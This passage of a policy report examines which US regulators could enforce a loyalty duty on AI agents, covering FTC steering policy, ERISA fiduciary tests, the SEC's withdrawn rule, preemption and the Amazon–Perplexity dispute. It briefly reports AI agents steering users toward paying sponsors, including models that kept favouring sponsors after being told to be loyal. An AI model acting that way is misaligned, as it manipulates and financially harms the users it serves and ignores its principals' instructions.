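| Loyal Agents (Consumer Reports and Stanford) | Providers that volunteer | The provider's own promise | Depends on the promise | Users under contract; FTC if the promise was deceptive |

Warner's draft and the ERISA model could be combined. The draft's ban on waivers would stop providers from removing the duty through their terms of service, and ERISA's treatment of pay would mean the FTC didn't have to prove what each user lost. The combination would also be harder on agents offered for free than either part alone, because a provider could not take an unapproved commission or ask its users to agree to one.

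## Who could enforce a loyalty duty on AI agents, and would it hold up in court?

No American regulator has clear power to impose a general duty of loyalty to users on AI agents, but several can already act against some kinds of disloyalty. Congress could settle most of the arguments that defeated the Labor Department's fiduciary rule by passing a law, but that law could still face free-speech objections, and a president could still control the agency that enforces it.

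### What could regulators do now?

| What the agent does | Main enforcer | Power under present law | What the enforcer has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops or books travel | FTC | Sue over unfair or deceptive conduct | Sued over false claims about AI products; proposed a policy on undisclosed steering |
| Recommends loans or makes payments | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Sue over unfair, deceptive or "abusive" conduct | Issued guidance on steering, then withdrew it |
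| Advises on securities | SEC | Enforce advisers' fiduciary duty and brokers' best interest standard | Penalised a robo-adviser; proposed a rule on conflicts in software, then withdrew it |
| Advises on a workplace plan | Labor Department | Enforce ERISA if the provider meets the five-part test | Restored that test in 2026 |
| Any of these | State attorneys general | Enforce state consumer law and some federal law | Settled a case over an AI product's accuracy |

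The FTC has the widest reach. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her. Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned exaggerated claims about what a product can do. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) cites actions against companies such as DoNotPay, which advertised an AI substitute for a lawyer, and Evolv, which sold weapons scanners. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would change that for disloyal agents by treating each violation as a breach of an FTC rule.

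The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can enforce something closer to a duty of loyalty, a ban on "abusive" conduct. Such conduct includes taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on a company to act in her interests. The ban might well cover an agent that recommended a payday lender because the lender paid the agent's provider, though the provider could argue that a general-purpose assistant is not a financial service. In 2024 the bureau issued guidance applying the ban to comparison sites that steer people toward the loans and credit cards that pay the site most. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but the ban is still law.

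State attorneys general can enforce the federal ban on abusive conduct against many companies even when the CFPB does not. They can also enforce their own states' consumer protection laws, most of which let injured customers sue as well. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over the company's claims about accuracy. That case, like the FTC's, was about honesty rather than loyalty.

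The SEC has come closest to penalizing a company for software that steers customers toward the company's own profit. In 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee. The SEC found that the software kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. It also found that Schwab had not disclosed its own analyses showing that this would usually lower clients' returns. A provider whose agent gives paid, personal advice on securities could owe the same fiduciary duty as those subsidiaries. The Supreme Court exempted publishers of impersonal investment commentary in 1985, but a provider would struggle to claim that exemption for an agent that reads a user's account and suggests trades.

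### The FTC's theory of undisclosed steering

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy about AI companies that distort their systems' answers (FTC, 2026). The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best answer to the user's request. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal may therefore be deceiving consumers.

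The FTC's examples are about ideology, such as a developer who adjusts factual answers to correct "historical injustices", but its reasoning fits hidden commissions better. People disagree about what counts as an unbiased answer to a historical question, whereas few travellers would knowingly ask for a more expensive flight because the airline pays the website. Sayyed, who once ran the FTC's policy planning office, argues that if undisclosed steering is deceptive, the principle must apply whatever the hidden goal is.

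The FTC would still have to prove what a company promised. Sayyed calls slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery, meaning vague boasts that reasonable consumers don't take literally, and he thinks the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence to show that people read more into them. A specific promise is much easier to enforce. If OpenAI's promise that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers turned out to be false, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case.

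A provider can also avoid liability by disclosing what it does. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice buried in the terms of service might not be enough, but a prominent and persistent one could be. Section 5 would then require the agent to be honest about its loyalties, but not to be loyal to the user. Labels also did little to protect people in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

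The proposal would not bind anyone even if the FTC adopted it. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To create binding requirements, the FTC would have to win individual cases or write a formal rule. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

### When would an agent's provider be an ERISA fiduciary?

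ERISA defines fiduciaries by what they do, so a company can become one without calling itself an adviser. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) that a developer whose system has power to make decisions about a plan's money could be a fiduciary even without a contract with the saver. If the agent only gives advice, whether the developer is a fiduciary depends on the five-part test.

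Suppose one worker asks an AI agent once whether to roll over her 401(k), while another lets an agent see her 401(k), remember her goals and suggest changes every month.

| Requirement | Single rollover question | Monthly advice on the 401(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about investments | Doubtful under the Deseret letter, unless the agent also recommends investments within the plan | Yes |
| Regular basis | No | Probably |
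| Mutual agreement or understanding | Doubtful | Open to dispute |
| A primary basis for decisions | Possibly | Probably |
| Tailored to the saver | Possibly | Yes |
| Fee or other compensation for the advice | Depends on how the provider earns money | Depends on how the provider earns money |

A worker who asks an AI agent for advice once would have no ERISA protection against a biased answer, while one who gets advice monthly would have a much better case. Regular contact is expensive for a human seller but costs a software company very little, so a test that exempts many one-time sellers could cover a larger share of AI agents than of human sellers.

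Under the 2023 Florida ruling, an agent that recommended a rollover and then managed the new IRA for ten years would not have given the plan regular advice. It could become a fiduciary only for the IRA, where savers have weaker protection.

A provider's terms of service might state that the agent offers only general information and that users should not rely on it. This warning is sensible for software that makes mistakes, but it could also defeat the "mutual agreement" part of the 1975 test. That test does not require a written agreement, so a court could look at how the company advertised the agent and what the agent did. In 2020 the Labor Department wrote that a disclaimer would not settle the question, but in March 2026 it withdrew the introduction containing that statement.

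Compensation is the least certain requirement. A subscription pays for advice, though the same fee also covers recipes and code. Advertisers pay for space beside the answers, and that payment may be too distant from the advice to count. A commission might count as payment for the sale rather than the advice. The test could therefore treat providers that charge subscriptions as fiduciaries but not those that earn commissions, even though commissions create a stronger reason to steer users. The 2007 ruling on brokers' fee-based accounts had a similarly awkward result.

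The five-part test does not protect a provider whose agent has discretionary power to trade. If the agent moves a worker's 401(k) money by itself, the provider will find it much harder to argue that it is not a fiduciary.

Fiduciary status would be a serious problem for a provider that earns commissions. The Labor Department's main exemption, PTE 2020-02, is open only to banks, insurers, brokers and registered investment advisers. With the 2024 changes gone, the exemption again excludes advice that software generates without a human professional's involvement.

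In 2006, Congress created another exemption, which lets the same kinds of firm advise savers through a computer model if an independent expert first certifies that the model is not biased toward the firm's own investments. Federal law therefore already contains a loyalty test for advice software, but Congress designed it for models that choose from a plan's menu of investments. Certifying an agent that answers the same question differently from one day to the next would be harder.

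### The SEC's failed rule on conflicts in software

The nearest precedent for a loyalty rule on AI agents is one the SEC proposed in July 2023 and abandoned in June 2025. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* would have required brokers and investment advisers to "eliminate, or neutralize" certain conflicts in the technology they use with investors, not just disclose them. InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts* (2023) reported that firms would have to check whether an algorithm favoured their own interests over the investor's.

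In the $200,000 rollover example, an app might recommend Product A partly because it pays the firm a $12,000 commission. Reg BI's limits on individual sellers' incentives would do little here. The SEC's proposal covered the software directly and would have required the firm to stop the commission from putting the firm's interests ahead of the saver's, for example by removing it from the app's calculation.

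The SEC approved the proposal by only 3–2, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins' *Algorithmic Allegiances*. One complaint was that the rule was too broad. It would have covered machine learning and language models, and could also have covered lookup tables, according to the law firm Dechert's summary, *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*. Firms would have had to test all this technology extensively and write policies for it. The Insured Retirement Institute, the annuity trade group that had opposed the Labor Department's 2016 rule, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". It pressed the SEC to withdraw or heavily revise the proposal and welcomed the withdrawal, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

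The SEC withdrew its predictive data analytics proposal together with 13 other proposals from the Biden years. The SEC said in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that any future rule would have to start with a new proposal.

The SEC's proposal failed because a new administration dropped it, rather than because its legal authority was weak. No court ever considered it, and because it had not yet become a rule, the administration did not have to formally repeal it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC must restrict "sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" where appropriate, which is a much clearer permission than the Labor Department had. Part of the proposal was still open to legal challenge, because the Fifth Circuit held in June 2024 that this power over advisers covers only their dealings with retail customers, and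 the SEC also wanted to protect investors in private funds.

The rule's breadth made it easy for opponents to attack. A rule about payments, such as one forbidding software to use commissions when ranking products, would have covered lookup tables only if they contained commissions. Even that rule would have covered only brokers and advisers, so it would not have applied to an AI company that could plausibly deny being either.

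### Which legal attacks could Congress prevent?

If the FTC wrote a loyalty rule without new legislation, opponents would probably argue that it had exceeded its statute, the argument that worked against the Labor Department. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have decided what a statute means without deferring to the agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers deception, which disclosure can cure, and unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Neither fits a disclosed commission with no visible cost to the user, so a rule banning all such payments would stretch the law.

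The FTC has also run into political trouble over ambitious consumer rules before. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. Congress responded by cutting back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls in an attack on the AI proposal.

An explicit act of Congress would largely resolve the objection about authority, especially if the statute itself contained the main duties. The AI AGENT Act does this with its bans on harming users and using their data for advertising. Companies could still challenge the rules the FTC wrote to fill in the details.

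Congress could also settle the argument over selling and advising. The Fifth Circuit relied on the traditional meaning of "fiduciary" and on ERISA's requirement that the fee be for advice. Warner's draft omits the word "fiduciary" from its duties, so a court would have less reason to apply the common law's requirement of trust and confidence. But the draft may not cover an agent that only makes recommendations. Congress could mostly fix this by stating that the duty covers recommendations and any payment connected with them.

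A free speech challenge is different because Congress can't override the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which content to present as expression. It did not decide whether an AI company's training choices have the same protection, and Justice Barrett noted that the question was open. In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Court applied rigorous scrutiny to a Colorado law restricting what licensed counsellors could say to clients. Sayyed reads the decision to mean that rules favouring one viewpoint are presumptively unconstitutional even when they govern a private conversation between a professional and a client.

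The digital rights group EFF (2026), in a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, objected that the FTC's proposal would have the government judge which AI answers are accurate enough. A loyalty duty is less vulnerable to that objection, because the FTC would have to decide whether a payment changed the recommendation, not which hotel is best. Tech Policy Press similarly thought that the AI AGENT Act's focus on commerce would avoid the most serious First Amendment arguments.

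The legal risk depends a good deal on how Congress writes the duty. A limit on commissions regulates payment, and booking a room or buying shares is conduct as well as speech. Courts also generally let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as "this hotel pays us". A penalty for describing a rival product too coldly would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge, even though such descriptions were a large part of the persuasion in the book experiment.

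No rule fully avoids this trade-off. Limits on pay are easier to defend in court, but they don't catch a company that steers users toward its own products without anyone paying it. A broad duty covers that conduct, but enforcing it requires examining what the agent said. In 2017 a Texas judge rejected the industry's free-speech challenge to the Labor Department's rule, but the Fifth Circuit decided the appeal on other grounds, so companies can still make the argument. *Chiles* probably strengthens it somewhat.

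### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress let the president dismiss the FTC's five commissioners only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

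DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling applies to the heads of most independent regulators, but that the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a case it decided the same day. The CFPB's director had already lost similar protection from removal in 2020, and the labor secretary never had any. The president now has much the same control over every federal enforcer in the table above.

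This matters for the AI AGENT Act because the FTC would run its registration and certification system. The FTC would have to coordinate its regulations with the CFPB and two banking regulators, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), but a president can also choose who leads those agencies. A president could press the FTC to treat a friendly company leniently or make registration difficult for a critic. Tech Policy Press singled out the registration system as assuming too much independence.

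Presidential control also has a democratic justification, since voters can hold a president responsible for what regulators do. But enforcement may change every four years, as the Labor Department's policy did. Congress can't restore the commissioners' old protection with an ordinary law, but it can let state attorneys general and users sue under the federal Act, so they could enforce the duty when the FTC would not.

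### Can states act alone?

States can pass their own loyalty laws unless valid federal law overrides them (*preemption*). Federal officials have tried repeatedly since 2025 to block state AI laws, with little legal effect so far. The table draws mainly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and, for the 2025 bills, on the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*.

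| Federal effort | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill | Senate removed it by 99–1 |
| Attempt to add a similar block to the 2025 defence bill | Congress dropped it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | In effect; created a Justice Department task force to sue states |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | A recommendation to Congress |
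| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Pending in the House |

In November 2025 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress not to put a moratorium on state AI regulation in the defence bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

The executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also tells the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state law. The FTC answered that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

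Several critics who usually favour light regulation found this unconvincing. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) pointed out that Section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. Sayyed added that a company can usually obey both laws by following the state's requirements and telling users that it does.

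A state loyalty law would be especially hard to attack on the FTC's theory, because the law would require agents to serve their users' goals, which the FTC claims consumers already expect.

Congress could preempt state laws much more effectively. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed to preempt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is a smaller bill that came from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable state law and rules for companies that deploy AI.

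A loyalty duty on agents' providers should mostly survive that wording. Audits are the most likely problem, because some companies both develop a model and run the agent built on it. If a state required these companies to hire an independent auditor to test for steering, they could argue that the federal Act forbids the requirement.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Her party, the Democrats, takes control of the House in January 2027.

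States may back down before a court rules, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the reason for the change, but a state considering a loyalty law has to expect to pay to defend it, even if the federal case against it is weak.

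## Will AI companies fight loyalty duties as brokers did?

AI companies and their trade groups have already used most of the brokers' arguments, but mainly against other kinds of AI rules. Few have taken a public position on a duty of loyalty, perhaps because Senator Warner published his AI AGENT Act only in June 2026. The companies' interests also conflict with each other. Some earn money from advertising and others from subscriptions, and some want to send agents into online shops whose owners are trying to block them.

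### What have companies said and spent?

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office published statements from environmental groups, universities and think tanks supporting three of the bills in his AI package, but it published none for the AI AGENT Act.

One trade group has since endorsed the draft. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Letter in Support of AI Agent Act* (2026), written for more than 150 financial technology companies, banks and partners, supports the bill's technical standards, its clause overriding inconsistent state laws and its working group on fraud. It doesn't mention the loyalty duty. The council said it was concentrating on subjects it had lobbied on before, so the omission doesn't imply opposition. But its general support is weak evidence that it will back the duty, because SIFMA also applauded a fiduciary standard for brokers before it backed dropping one.

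Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but give only one total for its spending, so they don't show how much it spent lobbying on a loyalty duty. Companies and their investors have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports a national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

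The first sum alone is about three times what the five main groups opposing the fiduciary rule spent on all their lobbying in 2014 and 2015. But both funds concern AI regulation in general, and neither sum shows a company's position on loyalty duties.

Maryland offers better evidence of how the industry might respond. In early 2026 its legislature considered two chatbot bills that share wording with the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law by Winters, Williams and Bouffard. Their employers are the privacy group EPIC, the children's group Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America, which campaigned for the Labor Department's fiduciary rule. The model law would stop providers from using conversations to choose or tailor advertisements, and would let users sue. It doesn't create a duty of loyalty, but it would block one way of profiting from what users confide.

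Two technology trade groups, TechNet (2026) and CCIA (2026), wrote to oppose the bills. A third technology group, Chamber of Progress, and an association of property insurers also opposed the House version, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026).

### Who would gain from a loyalty duty?

Warner's bill would impose duties on agents and also make large platforms let outside agents in. Those two parts affect companies differently:

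| Type of company | Loyalty duty | Open access to platforms | Closest match in the adviser fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that sells advertising | Threatens some income | Helps | Brokers paid by commission |
| Provider that sells subscriptions | Costs little income, adds liability | Helps | Fee-only planners |
| Platform with its own assistant | Restricts how the assistant sells | Lets rivals in | Firms selling their own funds |
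| Start-up building agents | Adds costs, may win users' trust | Main benefit | None |

Like the fee-only planners who backed the Labor Department's rule, AI providers that already charge subscriptions or flat fees could gain from a duty that costs their competitors more. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses built on advertising and user profiling, and to push providers toward charging this way.

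However, no subscription provider appears to have campaigned for such a duty. Liability may be one reason. A planner who promises to put a client first can be fairly sure of keeping that promise, but a provider can't be sure what its model will do. Many companies also belong in more than one row of the table. OpenAI sells subscriptions to some users and shows advertisements to others, so a loyalty duty would help one part of its business and hurt another.

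Planners could also use their professional association's ban on commissions to advertise their loyalty. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion of who could certify loyal agents, and one suggestion was a new professional association. A label that consumers recognised would give subscription providers more reason to want their rivals held to the same standard.

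If those providers did join the fight, they could spend far more than the planners did. The Financial Planning Coalition spent $40,000 on lobbying in 2015, while Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, 500 times as much.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The main court fight over shopping agents so far has been about access. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the shop. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

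Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Perplexity replied publicly that its assistant worked for the user alone and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising.

On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given hers. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court reasoned that the user, with the assistant's help, was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

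Judge Milan Smith wrote that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case is still open, since the appeals court decided only whether Perplexity could keep shopping in the meantime. According to Retail Insight Network, the court also limited its ruling to the facts before it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that unauthorised agents violate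 Amazon's conditions of use.

Some of Amazon's complaints are reasonable. It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Warner's bill would deal with part of this by making agents register and prove who they represent. But Amazon's spokesperson also said agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and the bill would take that decision away from large platforms. A platform would also break the law if it changed its terms of use to keep out an authorised agent (DLA Piper, 2026), which would make Amazon's contract argument much weaker.

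Advertising gives Amazon another reason to resist. Amazon sells advertisers the attention of shoppers, and it told the court that traffic from agents forces it to filter out false ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER. An agent loyal to the shopper might also ignore sponsored listings. The bill would require Amazon to admit rival agents, and Tech Policy Press points out that it would also require Alexa to act in customers' interests when it shops for them.

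Meta opposes Amazon on access but may side with it on loyalty duties. Winters and colleagues write that Meta has already started using people's AI chats to target advertising, which Senator Mark Warner's draft bill would forbid for covered agents. A bill that opened up the platforms without imposing a loyalty duty would suit Meta very well and would also satisfy many start-ups. A summary of the bill from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), presents it mainly as a way to avoid a market dominated by a few major companies.

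Start-ups might still accept loyalty duties in exchange for access. Brokers had no comparable incentive, because the fiduciary rule gave them nothing they didn't already have. A company that argues it should get access because its agent works only for the user would also look bad opposing a law that required this.

### Do the brokers' arguments work for AI?

Brokers warned that people with small accounts would lose access to advice. TechNet made a very similar argument in Maryland, writing that a ban on using chats to target advertisements would remove a main source of income for free services, so users would have to pay, see irrelevant advertisements or lose the service. CCIA had made almost the same argument a week earlier. Neither letter estimated how much income was at stake or how many people would lose a service, whereas the brokers had surveyed 21 firms.

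The argument deserves to be taken seriously. In the hypothetical test on hotel bookings, steering cost travellers an average of $7.20 per booking. Someone who books five times a year would lose $36, much less than the $96 a year she would pay for a loyal assistant at $8 a month. She would have to book 14 times a year before the subscription became cheaper. If a loyalty duty ended the free service, she might well be worse off. But with a payday loan or an annuity, one bad recommendation can cost more than many years of subscriptions.

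A loyalty duty need not end free services, though. If advertisers have no influence on ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI says, a ban on selling that influence would cost the company nothing. The objection is much stronger against the part of Warner's draft that would stop agents from using personal data for any advertising. People who can't afford ChatGPT's ad-free plans would also be the most exposed if advertisers began to influence the answers.

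Brokers also argued that they were selling, not advising. The closest AI equivalent is the argument that chatbots only provide information. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association opposed a New York bill against chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, saying it would hinder chatbots from giving basic information. TechNet asked whether Maryland's limits on "financial, legal, or medical advice" would prevent a chatbot from calculating compound interest. That is a fair criticism of a vague ban, but a loyalty duty could exclude general education, as the 2016 fiduciary rule did, and still cover an agent that picks an annuity and buys it.

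Providers could make more use of a version of this argument in Perplexity's defence, that the user is the one who acts and the agent is only her tool. A provider could then deny responsibility even for a completed purchase. The Ninth Circuit didn't go that far, since it left open what liability an agent's provider might have under other laws. The user may also have authorised the purchase without knowing that a merchant had paid for the recommendation. Companies' own marketing could be used against them too, as the annuity sellers' sworn statements were in 2016. A provider that advertises a personal agent will find it harder to argue in court that it sold only a tool.

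In comments to the FTC, NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, distinguished companies that train a model from those that build products on it. It argued that the company dealing with the public should make any disclosures, because the trainer may never learn that a particular product exists. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would instead make both companies fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes settings. NetChoice has the better case when a start-up secretly tells someone else's model to favour sponsors. But its distinction makes no difference when one company trains the model, runs the assistant and sells the advertisements, as OpenAI does.

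The claim that disclosure is enough has mostly appeared indirectly. NetChoice told the FTC that the ban on deception already applies to AI and should deter states from adding "superfluous rules". Such a ban mainly requires a provider to be honest about its conflicts of interest. Colorado's new AI law also replaced a duty of care with notices, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups.

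The industry's letters also contain a good argument against relying on disclosure. CCIA warned Maryland that people would ignore constant reminders that they were talking to a chatbot, because of "notice fatigue". They might just as easily ignore a notice that a hotel had paid for its place in a chatbot's answer. Labels also had little effect in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

Finally, brokers asked for a different regulator, and AI companies often do the same. Both technology groups told Maryland to leave data to the state's new privacy law, and NetChoice wants Congress to override state AI laws. Engine counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026, so the complaint about conflicting rules is serious, perhaps more so than it was for brokers. But that complaint is a reason to have a single national loyalty duty, and none of these groups has asked Congress for one.

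A national law could also leave users with less protection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, as saying that the bipartisan House draft from June "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Companies' objections to state laws may depend on what those laws require. According to Engine, OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on the safety of advanced models but endorsed a similar one in Illinois in 2026, arguing that a few large states could set a standard for everyone.

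### What could make this fight different?

A few companies run the most popular AI assistants, while thousands of firms and agents sell investments. This concentration should make a loyalty duty easier to enforce on AI companies, because one company's change of policy protects millions of users at once. But it probably also makes a duty harder to pass, because each large provider has enough at stake to pay for its own lobbying campaign and needs to coordinate with only a few others.

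The ability to test agents is a clearer argument for a loyalty duty. A regulator can't ask a broker for the same recommendation a thousand times, with and without a commission, but a provider can run that test on its agent. Statistics could then replace much of the argument about motives that made suitability cases difficult. TechNet and CCIA objected to monthly safety tests in Maryland, arguing that nobody can check an endless variety of conversations. That is less of a problem when testing for paid influence, which requires only a large sample of similar purchases.

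Tech Policy Press is more pessimistic about verifying loyalty. An agent often has to guess what its user wants, and an honest mistake can look like a choice made for the provider's benefit. A randomised test avoids much of this problem, because honest mistakes shouldn't become more common when a hotel starts paying the provider. The test works less well when a company favours its own products, since there may be no payment to switch off. Outsiders can't run it on their own, so the advantage also depends on a law that requires providers to run the test or give auditors access.

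AI providers have no large sales force living on commission, which should weaken opposition to a loyalty duty and make compliance cheaper. Brokers and insurance agents work in every congressional district, and many of them expected to lose income under the fiduciary rule. An AI provider can rewrite its model's instructions without cutting anyone's pay, although some models kept favouring sponsors after researchers told them to be loyal. Merchants that pay for recommendations could oppose the duty instead, especially small businesses that depend on online advertising to find customers.

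The business models are also young. ChatGPT has carried advertisements for less than a year, so a duty adopted soon would take away less existing income than one adopted in ten years. Established income can be slow to remove, as Australia found with the old commissions it had exempted from its ban. Amazon and Meta, however, have sold advertising for many years, so a duty would threaten income they already depend on. Reformers also have little evidence so far of harm from products in use. TechNet complained that Maryland's advertising limits came "without evidence this causes actual harm", and two SEC commissioners made a similar complaint about the proposed fiduciary standard in 2011.

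A duty that covered every kind of purchase would close the gaps that let a seller's obligations change with the product. It would also draw in more industries and regulators, which would probably make it harder to pass. Property insurers have already joined the technology companies in opposing Maryland's chatbot bill. The Consumer Bankers Association has separately warned that the federal limit on what consumers lose to unauthorised payments may not apply when agents are involved. Congress might therefore have to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes before it could agree on a loyalty duty.
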